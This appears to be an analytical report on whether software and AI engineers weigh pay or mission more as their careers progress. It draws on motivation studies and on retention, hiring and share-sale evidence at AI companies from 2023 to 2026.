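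The motive closest to mission that Zacher and colleagues discuss is the wish to support and guide younger people. Its correlation with age was 0.10, or 0.16 in studies that covered an age range of at least 40 years. It differs from mission because a senior engineer could satisfy it by mentoring juniors, whatever the company's purpose.

Part of the age pattern may reflect career stage. *Age-related differences in work motivation* also found that older employees responded less to extrinsic rewards and more to intrinsic ones, but the differences shrank after accounting for gender, university education and experience as a manager. People's sense of how much time they have left may matter too. In *What about time?*, a survey of 186 workers at a Dutch taxi company, age had almost no relationship with motivation once the analysis included how much time and opportunity people thought they had left.

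Comparisons of younger and older engineers mostly use data from a single date, so they can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. They also leave out people who have stopped working. If the engineers who care most about money save hard and retire at 45, the remaining 50-year-olds will seem less interested in money even if nobody's motives have changed.

For *Future Time Perspective and Promotion Focus as Determinants of Intra-individual Change* (2014), Kooij, Bal and Kanfer surveyed staff at a Dutch university every year from 2008 to 2011. Staff who came to see less time ahead of them tended to focus less on their ambitions, and those who focused less on their ambitions tended to care less about growth at work. But the changes were small. Of the 1,429 people who answered the first survey, only 301 were in the final analysis, and those who dropped out were younger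 and slightly keener on growth. Three years is also too short to show how people change over a thirty-year career.

### PhD students who lose interest in academia

A PhD can change people's preferences more quickly. Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, surveyed 854 science and engineering students at 39 American universities in 2010, when they were in their first or second year, and again in 2013. Both times, the students rated how attractive they found a university research career, leaving aside whether jobs were available.

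The share of students who found it attractive fell from 80 percent in the first survey to 60 percent in the second. Fifty-five percent of all students stayed interested, and their average rating barely changed. Another 25 percent lost interest, and their average rating dropped from 4.3 to 2.2 out of 5. Five percent became interested, and 15 percent were not interested in either survey. A comparison of junior and senior students would have shown the same overall fall, but it might have suggested that all students had become slightly less interested.

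Roach and Sauermann then compared those who stayed interested with those who lost interest.

| | Stayed interested, 2010 → 2013 | Lost interest, 2010 → 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of a graduate's chance of a faculty job | 49% → 34% | 49% → 29% |
| Thought research funding was readily available | 38% → 15% | 36% → 15% |
| Interested in basic research | 92% → 92% | 87% → 53% |
| Interested in turning research into products | 42% → 38% | 44% → 55% |
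| Considered freedom to choose projects important | 92% → 88% | 86% → 61% |
| Considered income important | 79% → 80% | 78% → 80% |

Students who lost interest in academic careers and those who stayed interested both became much more pessimistic about jobs and funding, so this pessimism doesn't explain why only one group lost interest. That group differed in having a weaker interest in basic research and in choosing their own projects. Confidence may also have played a part. Both groups had published more papers, but only the students who stayed interested came to rate their research ability more highly relative to their peers.

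The importance of income hardly changed in either group. That is evidence against the idea that these students turned away from universities because they cared more about money than before, though a yes-or-no measure of importance could miss a moderate change. But pay can have more influence on a decision even if it matters no more to the student, because she cares less about what the university offers. A student who used to demand an extra $30,000 to give up choosing her own projects, and now demands only $5,000, will accept many company offers she would once have refused.

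This also affects how to interpret the pay of people who leave academia. If they stopped valuing academic freedom before they left, a higher salary did not compensate them for losing it. Roach and Sauermann caution, however, that students may decide to leave first and then persuade themselves that they never much wanted to do basic research.

Computer scientists were less likely than most to lose interest in an academic career. Of the 87 in the study, 15 percent lost interest and 8 percent gained it, leaving 73 percent interested in 2013. The first two percentages represent only about 13 and 7 people. The study also ended before top industry pay for AI researchers rose to its later levels, and results from one group of students can't show how a more recent group would respond.

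### Why open-source developers start and why they stay

Programmers can work on open-source software without an employer, so their reasons for doing it are less tied to earning a living. In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021) surveyed 242 contributors in 2020, most of them unpaid, and asked why they had started and why they continued. Contributors answered in their own words and could give several reasons.

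| Reason | For starting | For continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Needed the software themselves | 29% | 22% |
| Learning | 21% | 23% |
| Altruism | 18% | 27% |
| Belief in open source | 13% | 9% |
| Pay | 12% | 17% |
| Fun | 9% | 19% |
| Career | 4% | 7% |

Gerosa and colleagues conclude that contributing to open source often turns extrinsic motives into intrinsic ones. Fun and altruism became more common, but so did most other reasons, because people gave about 23 percent more reasons for continuing than for starting. As a share of all reasons given, fun rose from 7 to 12 percent and altruism from 14 to 17 percent, while pay stayed at about 10 percent. Belief in open source, the answer closest to commitment to a cause, fell from 10 to 5 percent.

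Motives changed differently for veterans and newcomers. Of the 65 people with at least 15 years in open source, 5 named pay as a reason they started and 16 named it as a reason they continued. For altruism, the numbers were 10 and 22. The rise in both suggests that one motive need not displace the other. Among the 63 people with three years or less, neither became more common, but the number who named their career rose from 4 to 12.

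Contributors aged 35 or over had about four times the odds of naming pay as a reason for continuing, compared with younger ones. This may be because more of them had paid work, rather than because they valued money more highly. Unpaid volunteers can't give pay as a reason, and companies are more likely to hire people who have already proved themselves. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the general finding that older workers care less about pay.

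The study also has the usual problems of recall and survivorship bias. Someone who started in 2000 had to remember their reasons 20 years later, and may have made them more practical or more idealistic than they were. The study missed people who had become bored or disillusioned and stopped contributing, so some of the apparent growth in fun as a motive could be due to people who don't enjoy the work leaving.

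Gerosa and colleagues also compared their results with three surveys from 2000 to 2002. Those surveys asked somewhat different questions, so the researchers compared only how the shared items ranked. In every survey, learning ranked first or second and being paid ranked at or near the bottom. Compared with one early survey, enjoying helping others rose from seventh place to second. Enhancing one's reputation fell from third to fifth in that comparison but rose in the other two, from tenth to fifth and from eleventh to sixth. Needing the software for work dropped from third to seventh in one comparison.

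These are differences between the contributors of two periods, not changes in individuals. In the early 2000s, programmers often had to write the tools they needed, but by 2020 they could usually find existing ones, so they had less reason to contribute for their own use, regardless of temperament.

In *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026) found no sign that being paid for something that began as a hobby spoils the enjoyment. Intrinsic motives were no more strongly related than extrinsic ones to how much people contributed. They were more strongly related to the intention to continue than to effort, and this gap was larger than for extrinsic motives. If a developer says she now contributes for fun, that is a better guide to whether she intends to carry on than to how much she will do.

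### From studying software to working in it

Interviews with employed engineers suggest that motives become more practical over time. For *Why Do We Code?* (2025), Chang, Guizani and Johnson asked 15 people why they had studied software engineering and then pursued it as a career. Fourteen mentioned curiosity as a reason to learn, but nobody mentioned it as a reason for their career. Eleven said their motives had changed over time to include personal and career goals, such as income, job security and the chance to live abroad. One said stability had become more important to him as he got older.

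Curiosity may have disappeared from the answers partly because the questions differed. Chang and colleagues asked what had motivated people to "build knowledge" in software engineering, wording that almost prompts them to say they were curious. A question about pursuing a career prompts answers about money and prospects. An engineer could easily have given both answers without becoming any less curious.

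The wish to do something useful persisted alongside practical goals. Two people gave having an impact as a reason to study, and six gave it as a reason for their career, although "impact" ranged from helping customers to doing work that matters.

The 15 participants came from the researchers' own networks, and only one was over 34. The interviews show how people describe a change in their motives, but they can't be used to estimate how common such changes are. They also provide little evidence about engineers in mid-career or later.

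Nine of the 15 described difficulty finding a job, including employers who expected new graduates to have experience already. A weak job market can make beginners look more concerned with pay and security than they will be a few years later. It also makes their choices less informative about their motives, because a graduate who gets one offer after six months of searching will probably take it, whether the employer makes medical software or gambling apps.

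### Savings and family commitments

Older engineers tend to have had more time to save, so some apparent effects of age may be effects of wealth. Someone who sold valuable shares at 30 can give pay less weight than a colleague of 50 with no savings. Children and a mortgage can make pay matter more.

Suppose three engineers of the same age each earn $300,000 and care equally about an employer's mission. Each would give up 22 percent of the money they have to spend, ignoring tax, to serve it. The first has no other income or unusual expenses, and would accept a pay cut of $66,000. The second has sold shares and can spend another $400,000 a year from the proceeds, and would accept a cut of $154,000. The third has to set aside $150,000 a year for a mortgage and childcare, and would accept a cut of $33,000.

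| Engineer | Money available to spend | Pay cut they would accept | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No savings or commitments | $300,000 | $66,000 | 22% |
| Sold shares | $700,000 | $154,000 | 51% |
| Mortgage and childcare | $150,000 | $33,000 | 11% |

A researcher who saw only job choices might conclude that the engineer who sold shares was almost five times as devoted to the mission as the parent. The same person could also move from one row to another within a few years, and might look mercenary when her children are small and idealistic after her company goes public, even though her views haven't changed.

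Experienced tech workers seemed to give up a larger share of pay for remote work than less experienced ones, though the difference may have been due to chance. If it was real, it may have been because they had children to collect from school or more savings, rather than because of experience itself.

Roach and Sauermann's study offers a limited test of family circumstances. Neither getting married during the PhD nor having children was significantly related to losing interest in academia, but the estimate for children is very imprecise. For women, each additional child was associated with a 47 percent higher risk of losing interest relative to staying interested, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 25 percent lower to 190 percent higher. Few first-year students probably became parents within three years. The study also measured interest in academia rather than willingness to accept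 lower pay.

A researcher could isolate the effect of wealth by comparing engineers of the same age who joined similar startups in the same year, some of which happened to succeed. If the engineers who became rich then turned down better-paid offers more often, their wealth would be a likely reason, because much of the difference in savings would be due to luck. The researcher would need to look at the offers they refused as well as the jobs they took, since working at a successful startup also attracts better offers.

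Accounts from AI companies are anecdotal, and not all of them suggest that wealth makes people indifferent to pay. The financial adviser Tara Shulman's newly rich clients still worried about money. Someone with $5 million who expects never to earn a high salary again may worry more about the next pay cheque than someone with modest savings and 30 years of secure work ahead.

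## What hiring and departures at AI companies show, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have competed for researchers and engineers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 some offers were reportedly worth more than $100 million. People who accept or refuse these offers are making real choices about more money than any experimenter could pay them.

### How long employees stay

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles. The last column of the table converts its retention rates into annual attrition rates, assuming that employees leave at a constant rate.

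| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Accounts differ on whom these figures cover. SignalFire describes people hired at least two years earlier and counts those still at the company at the end of their second year. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) instead describes people hired over the last two years. That group would include someone who had started the previous month, which would raise the retention rate of any company that was hiring quickly. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives hiring dates from 2021 to early 2023, which fits SignalFire's description.

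The 80 percent figure therefore describes people who joined Anthropic when it was a small startup. According to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employee millionaires* (2026), the company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024. It had about 5,300 when it listed its shares in November 2026, so more than four-fifths of its staff had been there for less than two years. Nobody can yet calculate a two-year retention rate for the new hires whose motives worried Dario Amodei.

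Meta's retention figure is hard to compare with the others. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately, so SignalFire used the whole company, which cut about 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, and layoffs lower the retention rate just as resignations do. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is small: if 150 people at Anthropic met the definition, two percentage points would be three people.

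SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Differences in company size could explain part of this. If one company had 1,000 engineers, another had 250, and 2 percent of each group switched to the other company, 20 people would move to the smaller company and five to the larger one. The ratio would be 4 to 1, although engineers at both were equally likely to switch. SignalFire acknowledges that DeepMind's larger team was "ripe for movement", but doesn't mention adjusting for size when it describes its methods.

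### Newer figures from 2026

SignalFire (2026) found that the leading AI companies increasingly resemble large technology companies, with similar shares of staff in sales, marketing and design. A company-wide retention rate would therefore be a weaker guide to researcher retention than it was in 2023. SignalFire published no new retention rates for individual AI companies.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

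These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. If two companies with 1,000 employees each lose 100 in a year, their employees are equally likely to leave. But if one company hires 200 people that year and the other hires 2,000, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 20 to 1.

Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. A company that hires 22 people for each departure gains 21, so dividing its growth by 21 gives the departures:

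departures per 100 employees at the start of the year = percentage growth ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152 percent a year and OpenAI's by 97 percent, which implies about 7 departures per 100 employees at Anthropic (152 ÷ 21) and about 21 at OpenAI (97 ÷ 4.7). The exact numbers are unreliable because the calculation mixes average growth since 2022 with ratios for 2025. But growth alone doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's advantage, so its research staff probably did leave less often than OpenAI's.

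Meta's record depends on the measure used. It has the lowest retention rate of SignalFire's four companies, yet SignalFire's data in August 2025 showed two engineers joining Meta for each one who left. That was the best ratio among the large technology companies, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Semafor also cautioned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to assess because the companies were so young and small.

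### Why staying does not reveal a motive

Pay alone can produce high retention. In a hypothetical case, an engineer joins an AI company with a $1 million grant of shares that vests evenly over four years. After one year, shares originally worth $750,000 are still unvested. If the company's value has risen fivefold by then, leaving would cost her $3.75 million.

Another company now offers her $1 million a year more for the next three years. At the original share price she would gain $2.25 million by moving, but at the new price she would lose $750,000, so she stays. A colleague with an identical grant also stays, but he would never leave anyway because he believes in the mission. SignalFire would count both as retained.

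Rises of this size have been common at AI companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was arranging for some employees to sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion. Nine months later, Anthropic's valuation was more than four times as high. The price of each share rose by less because the company had issued new shares.

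The value of the unvested shares an engineer gives up by leaving can also fall within days. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). An engineer with $3.75 million in unvested shares at the opening price would have had about $2.75 million five days later. A rival could then have tempted her with about $1 million less, even if she felt the same about her work.

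But unvested shares don't explain SignalFire's whole ranking. Between early 2023 and March 2025, OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold, from roughly $29 billion to $300 billion, while the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, less than doubled. Yet OpenAI kept a smaller proportion of its staff than DeepMind, the opposite of what would be expected if employees stayed mainly to avoid losing equity.

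Something else, not necessarily mission, must have pushed people out of OpenAI or kept them at DeepMind. Nolan (2025) describes reports that DeepMind enforced clauses barring some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, and paid them their normal salary during that time. OpenAI's staff may also have received more offers from competitors than DeepMind's did.

*What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), which SignalFire wrote with an Anthropic recruiter, nonetheless asserts that most Anthropic employees stay because they believe in what they are building. It cites no employee survey to support this, and LinkedIn profiles can't show why people stay. SignalFire also invests in AI startups, and much of the article tells founders that they can attract talent without large budgets, which many of them would like to hear.

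The same article reports that 88 percent of candidates for technical jobs at Anthropic accepted their offers. The company interviews every candidate about culture and turns away strong people who don't care about its mission. Those who pass should be unusually likely to accept an offer. They may be committed to the mission or just good at sounding committed, and in either case they would also have liked the pay.

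### Share sales and gifts at Anthropic

Anthropic's listing provided some better evidence of what its employees want, because they can now decide what to do with their money. IANS estimates that about 5,100 employees, or 96 percent of the staff, were millionaires on paper, and that nearly 2,800 of them held more than $10 million each. Employees other than the founders could reportedly sell a limited part of their shares from the first day.

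Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days for the rest. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the question of departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, but it will be hard to answer before the restrictions end in spring 2027.

The seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the listing itself. These sales are weak evidence that money mattered to them, because they amounted to only about 1.4 percent of the founders' equity. Pollard reports that the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. Their total equity was therefore worth about $140 billion, or $20 billion each on average.

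The pledges don't prove much yet either. Canelakes found that Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Founders can therefore back out without breaking any legal obligation.

Employees' donations are more informative, because people who wanted only to be rich would be unlikely to pledge shares to charity. About half of the staff do so through a programme, and Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion. That is roughly a tenth of the $232 billion that Compton reported employees held in total.

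But the company makes giving unusually attractive. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer ones, so a longer-serving employee can direct $4 million to charity by giving up $1 million. The $23 billion therefore reflects both generosity and the match, and doesn't measure how much employees would have given without it.

The programme can also give an altruist a reason to stay until her shares vest. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example plans to donate a third of her $3.75 million when it vests and will get the three-for-one match. If she leaves before then, charities lose $5 million. She might stay to fund malaria nets, even if she wants a different employer and doesn't care about Anthropic's mission.

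Anthropic's mission is also part of its legal structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, which the company must balance against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic also created a class of shares for employees that has no financial value but carries votes on certain limited matters. Employees can't choose these shares in place of ordinary ones, so the shares don't show how much anyone values having a say.

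OpenAI's employees have become rich without the company listing on the stock market. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI evidently also believed that money could persuade particular people to stay. Nolan (2025) cites a Reuters report of retention bonuses of more than $2 million, with equity increases of $20 million or more, for people considering a move to Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

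### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta began hiring for a new AI group, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached many candidates personally. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) counted 41 publicly reported moves between leading AI companies from January 2025 to August 2026. Twenty-four of those moves were to Meta, and 13 people joined it in June 2025 alone.

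The size of Meta's offers was disputed from the start. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, denied that they had received such bonuses. Altman had a reason to make those who left look greedy, and they had a reason to play down the sums.

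Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher with his own startup, reportedly turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg. His first refusal alone would have suggested that money could not persuade him. If only the pay had changed, the least he would have accepted was somewhere between the two offers. But the meeting may also have changed what he expected of the job, such as how much influence or computing power he would have.

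Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly refused an offer from Meta in the summer of 2025 that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over several years. Meta disputes that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta that October. His startup's prospects, the terms of the offer or his own wishes could have changed in the meantime, so neither decision alone shows what he wanted most.

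Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's employees. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that he said matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. An individual raise can also make the recipient's job worse, since colleagues may resent someone who earns fifty times as much for similar work.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a different reason why so few of its employees accepted Meta's offers. On a podcast in July 2025, he said they saw the best outcome at Meta as making money and the best outcome at Anthropic as affecting the future of humanity. He added that people's circumstances differ and that he didn't blame anyone who accepted.

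Mann's explanation is plausible, but he was describing other people's motives and had an interest in presenting his company as devoted to its mission. His explanation also leaves out employees' shares in the company. Anthropic's latest valuation at the time was $61.5 billion. A hypothetical employee might have held $10 million in shares at that valuation and stood to lose them all by accepting a $100 million offer from Meta. Ignoring salaries, staying would pay as much as leaving if Anthropic's value rose tenfold, to $615 billion.

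If she was certain of that rise, refusing cost her nothing. If she gave it a 50% chance and expected the shares to be worthless otherwise, their expected value was $50 million, so refusing cost her $50 million on average. Anthropic's valuation later reached $1.5 trillion. Shares worth $10 million in mid-2025 could by then have been worth over $200 million, before accounting for dilution from new shares. In hindsight, refusing looks very profitable, whatever her reasons were.

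Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Anyone who leaves early gives up most of a large share grant, so these departures suggest that pay could attract researchers to Meta more easily than it could make them like the work. Those who left may also have had equally good offers elsewhere.

### Researchers who left Google in 2026

Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers in June 2026, within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who jointly led development of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic.

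Shazeer was already very rich. He reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from a 2024 deal in which Google paid about $2.7 billion and brought him back from his startup, Character.AI. A larger salary would have changed his life much less than most people's. He had also left Google once before, in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. Influence over products is therefore a plausible motive, though he may also have wanted more money.

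Jumper's decision is just as hard to classify, because Anthropic could offer him both its mission and shares in a company that turned out to be five months away from a record stock market listing. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the reasons for the recent departures included large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research laboratory and were "suddenly" asked to build products for Google. This shift resembles the changes in employment model that preceded higher turnover at Silicon Valley startups in the 1990s.

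The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had also made publishing harder, with a stricter review process and a six-month delay for some papers. Zeki found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, and suggested that the new rules may have made the company less attractive to researchers.

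The earlier evidence on biologists makes this plausible, but where people went does not fit it especially well. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 60 percent joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also sell products and keep much of their research secret. People who mainly wanted to publish would have had more reason to join a university. More rivals had also begun recruiting in Europe, which would have reduced DeepMind's share even if its own appeal had not changed.

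The departure of a Nobel laureate can make ordinary turnover look dramatic. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 authors named on the main AlphaFold paper, published in 2021, had left DeepMind by August 2026. That is about 11 percent a year, almost the same as the annual loss implied by SignalFire's figure for the whole company.

### Colleagues, computing power and time

Many of these people moved in groups. The three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office had joined it together from DeepMind only months before they went to Meta. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start a company with three senior colleagues. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had recruited 20 OpenAI employees by the time she announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, according to Nolan.

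When people move together, each person's choice is weaker evidence of what motivates them. If 20 people follow a leader to a new company, some may have been indifferent to its pay and purpose and wanted only to keep working with her. A company that attracts one admired researcher can therefore hire several others for less than it would have had to pay them separately. Groups can also bargain together for money, so moving with friends doesn't prove that friendship mattered.

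Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their preferred technical approach. Computing power probably explains moves from universities and small startups better than moves between the largest companies, which all have plenty. Lilian Weng, who cited her health when she left Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve later AI systems. That work presumably needs more computing power than most startups can afford.

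The largest companies also attract people by offering access to unreleased AI models. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, and the economist Bharat Chandar, of Stanford, point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that employees can use models months ahead of public ones. A researcher could value this access for the interesting work it makes possible or for the advantage it gives in the next job.

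Some researchers believe that AI will soon automate much AI research, and this belief complicates their choices further. A researcher might have to choose between earning $3 million a year at one company and $1 million at another whose mission she prefers. If she expects high pay to last 20 years, she can take the second job now and earn more later. If she expects it to end in three years, the second job will cost her $6 million that she may never have another chance to earn.

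The same belief can make the mission more urgent. If machines will do most of the research in three years, a researcher may have only until then to affect how the technology develops. Thinking that time is short therefore gives her more reason both to take the money and to turn it down, and her choice depends on how much she already cared about money and the mission.

### Leaving or refusing on principle

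Chandar and Frazier chose to stay outside the AI companies because, they argue, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what these companies build when professors and students leave universities to join them. Concern about AI's effects on the world can therefore lead some people to turn down AI companies, even though it leads others to join. But avoiding a type of employer doesn't show how much pay someone would give up over that concern, as rejecting a specific offer would.

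Others have left because they objected to what their employer was doing. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee objected to Google's sale of cloud computing to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people that January. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

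Anthropic has lost people for similar reasons. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues endorsed his concerns but kept their jobs. They may have stayed because they thought they could do more good from inside, or because they didn't want to give up their shares. A retention figure would count these colleagues as successes even though they shared Coxon's concerns.

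High retention is an ambiguous sign that employees care about a company's mission. Those who do care have a reason to stay, but also a reason to leave if they stop trusting the company to pursue it. Employees who care only about pay have no reason to resign over a broken promise about safety unless it threatens the share price, so a company with many idealists could lose more people after a controversy than one with none.

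Employers seem to take seriously the possibility that money alone won't keep their researchers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the company's policies to what it was seeing in its own technology, so the researchers may have had less influence than they believed. Still, a company that could keep employees with money alone would have little reason to listen to their views on regulation.

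### The OpenAI staff letter

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the board left.

At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so employees who wanted to sell had a strong reason to sign.

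Employees who cared about OpenAI's mission could also have had a reason to sign the letter. Signatories accused the board of undermining the mission, and some may have sincerely believed that OpenAI could not pursue it without Altman or most of its staff. The board's supporters could appeal to the same mission, because OpenAI had given its board the power to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Even if all the signatories were sincere, their signatures would not show that they valued the mission more than money, since by their own account signing served both.

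The pending sale can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so around half of its staff had been there for less than a year. Many of these newer employees probably had few or no vested shares to sell, yet most of them must have signed. They still had reason to worry about the future value of their equity.

Signing also carried little risk. Microsoft had promised jobs with matching pay to anyone who left, and nobody would have to leave if the threat worked. As more people signed, refusing became less attractive, because anyone who stayed might have few colleagues left. Employees could also see who had signed, which added social pressure. The letter is good evidence that employees wanted the company they had joined to survive, but very weak evidence of what they valued most about it.

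### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo's motive for leaving OpenAI in April 2024 is much clearer. He worked on AI governance there and resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached or surpassed human abilities. OpenAI's exit documents asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing vested equity.

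Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose his equity, which was reportedly worth about $1.7 million and which he put at about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

Unlike the employees who signed the letter, Kokotajlo had to choose between money and principle. He had already decided to resign, so interesting work, colleagues and salary were no longer at stake. He could keep his equity only by signing away his freedom to criticise OpenAI. His refusal shows that he valued that freedom at least as much as he thought the shares were worth, which was more than $1.7 million if he expected them to rise. OpenAI's valuation rose almost sixfold by October 2025, which would have made his shares worth close to $10 million before allowing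 for dilution from new shares.

He wanted the freedom to criticise OpenAI so that he could warn people if it might fail to serve its stated mission. His motive was therefore closely connected to that mission, though not quite the same. He may also have expected some benefit to his reputation, but few people would think that a safe trade for most of their family's savings.

His case can't show how many of his colleagues would have done the same. Other departing employees signed, and some of them may have cared as much about AI safety but had children, debts or no plans to speak publicly. Employees with nothing critical to say would have lost nothing by signing, so these signatures are as hard to interpret as those on the 2023 letter.

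### Which decisions become famous

Keenable's 41 publicly reported moves are a tiny part of the market. Zeki tracked more than 20,000 researchers and engineers, most of whom will never have their job offers reported in the press. The well-known cases involve people with exceptional bargaining power, who are often already rich enough that another few million dollars is unimportant to them.

Acceptances are also easier to discover than refusals. In an invented example, 100 researchers receive enormous offers and 20 accept. All 20 become known when they start their new jobs, but only 8 of the 80 refusals reach the press. A reader would conclude from the 28 known decisions that 71 percent of the researchers accepted, when only 20 percent did.

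Publicity can also bias the record in the other direction. Companies tend to publicise employees who turned down very large offers, and people who resign on principle often write about it, as the former DeepMind employee did, but hardly anyone publishes an essay about leaving for a higher salary. The famous cases therefore probably exaggerate both how many researchers accept enormous offers and how many resign on principle. They leave out most of the engineers who chose between two good jobs without publicly explaining why.
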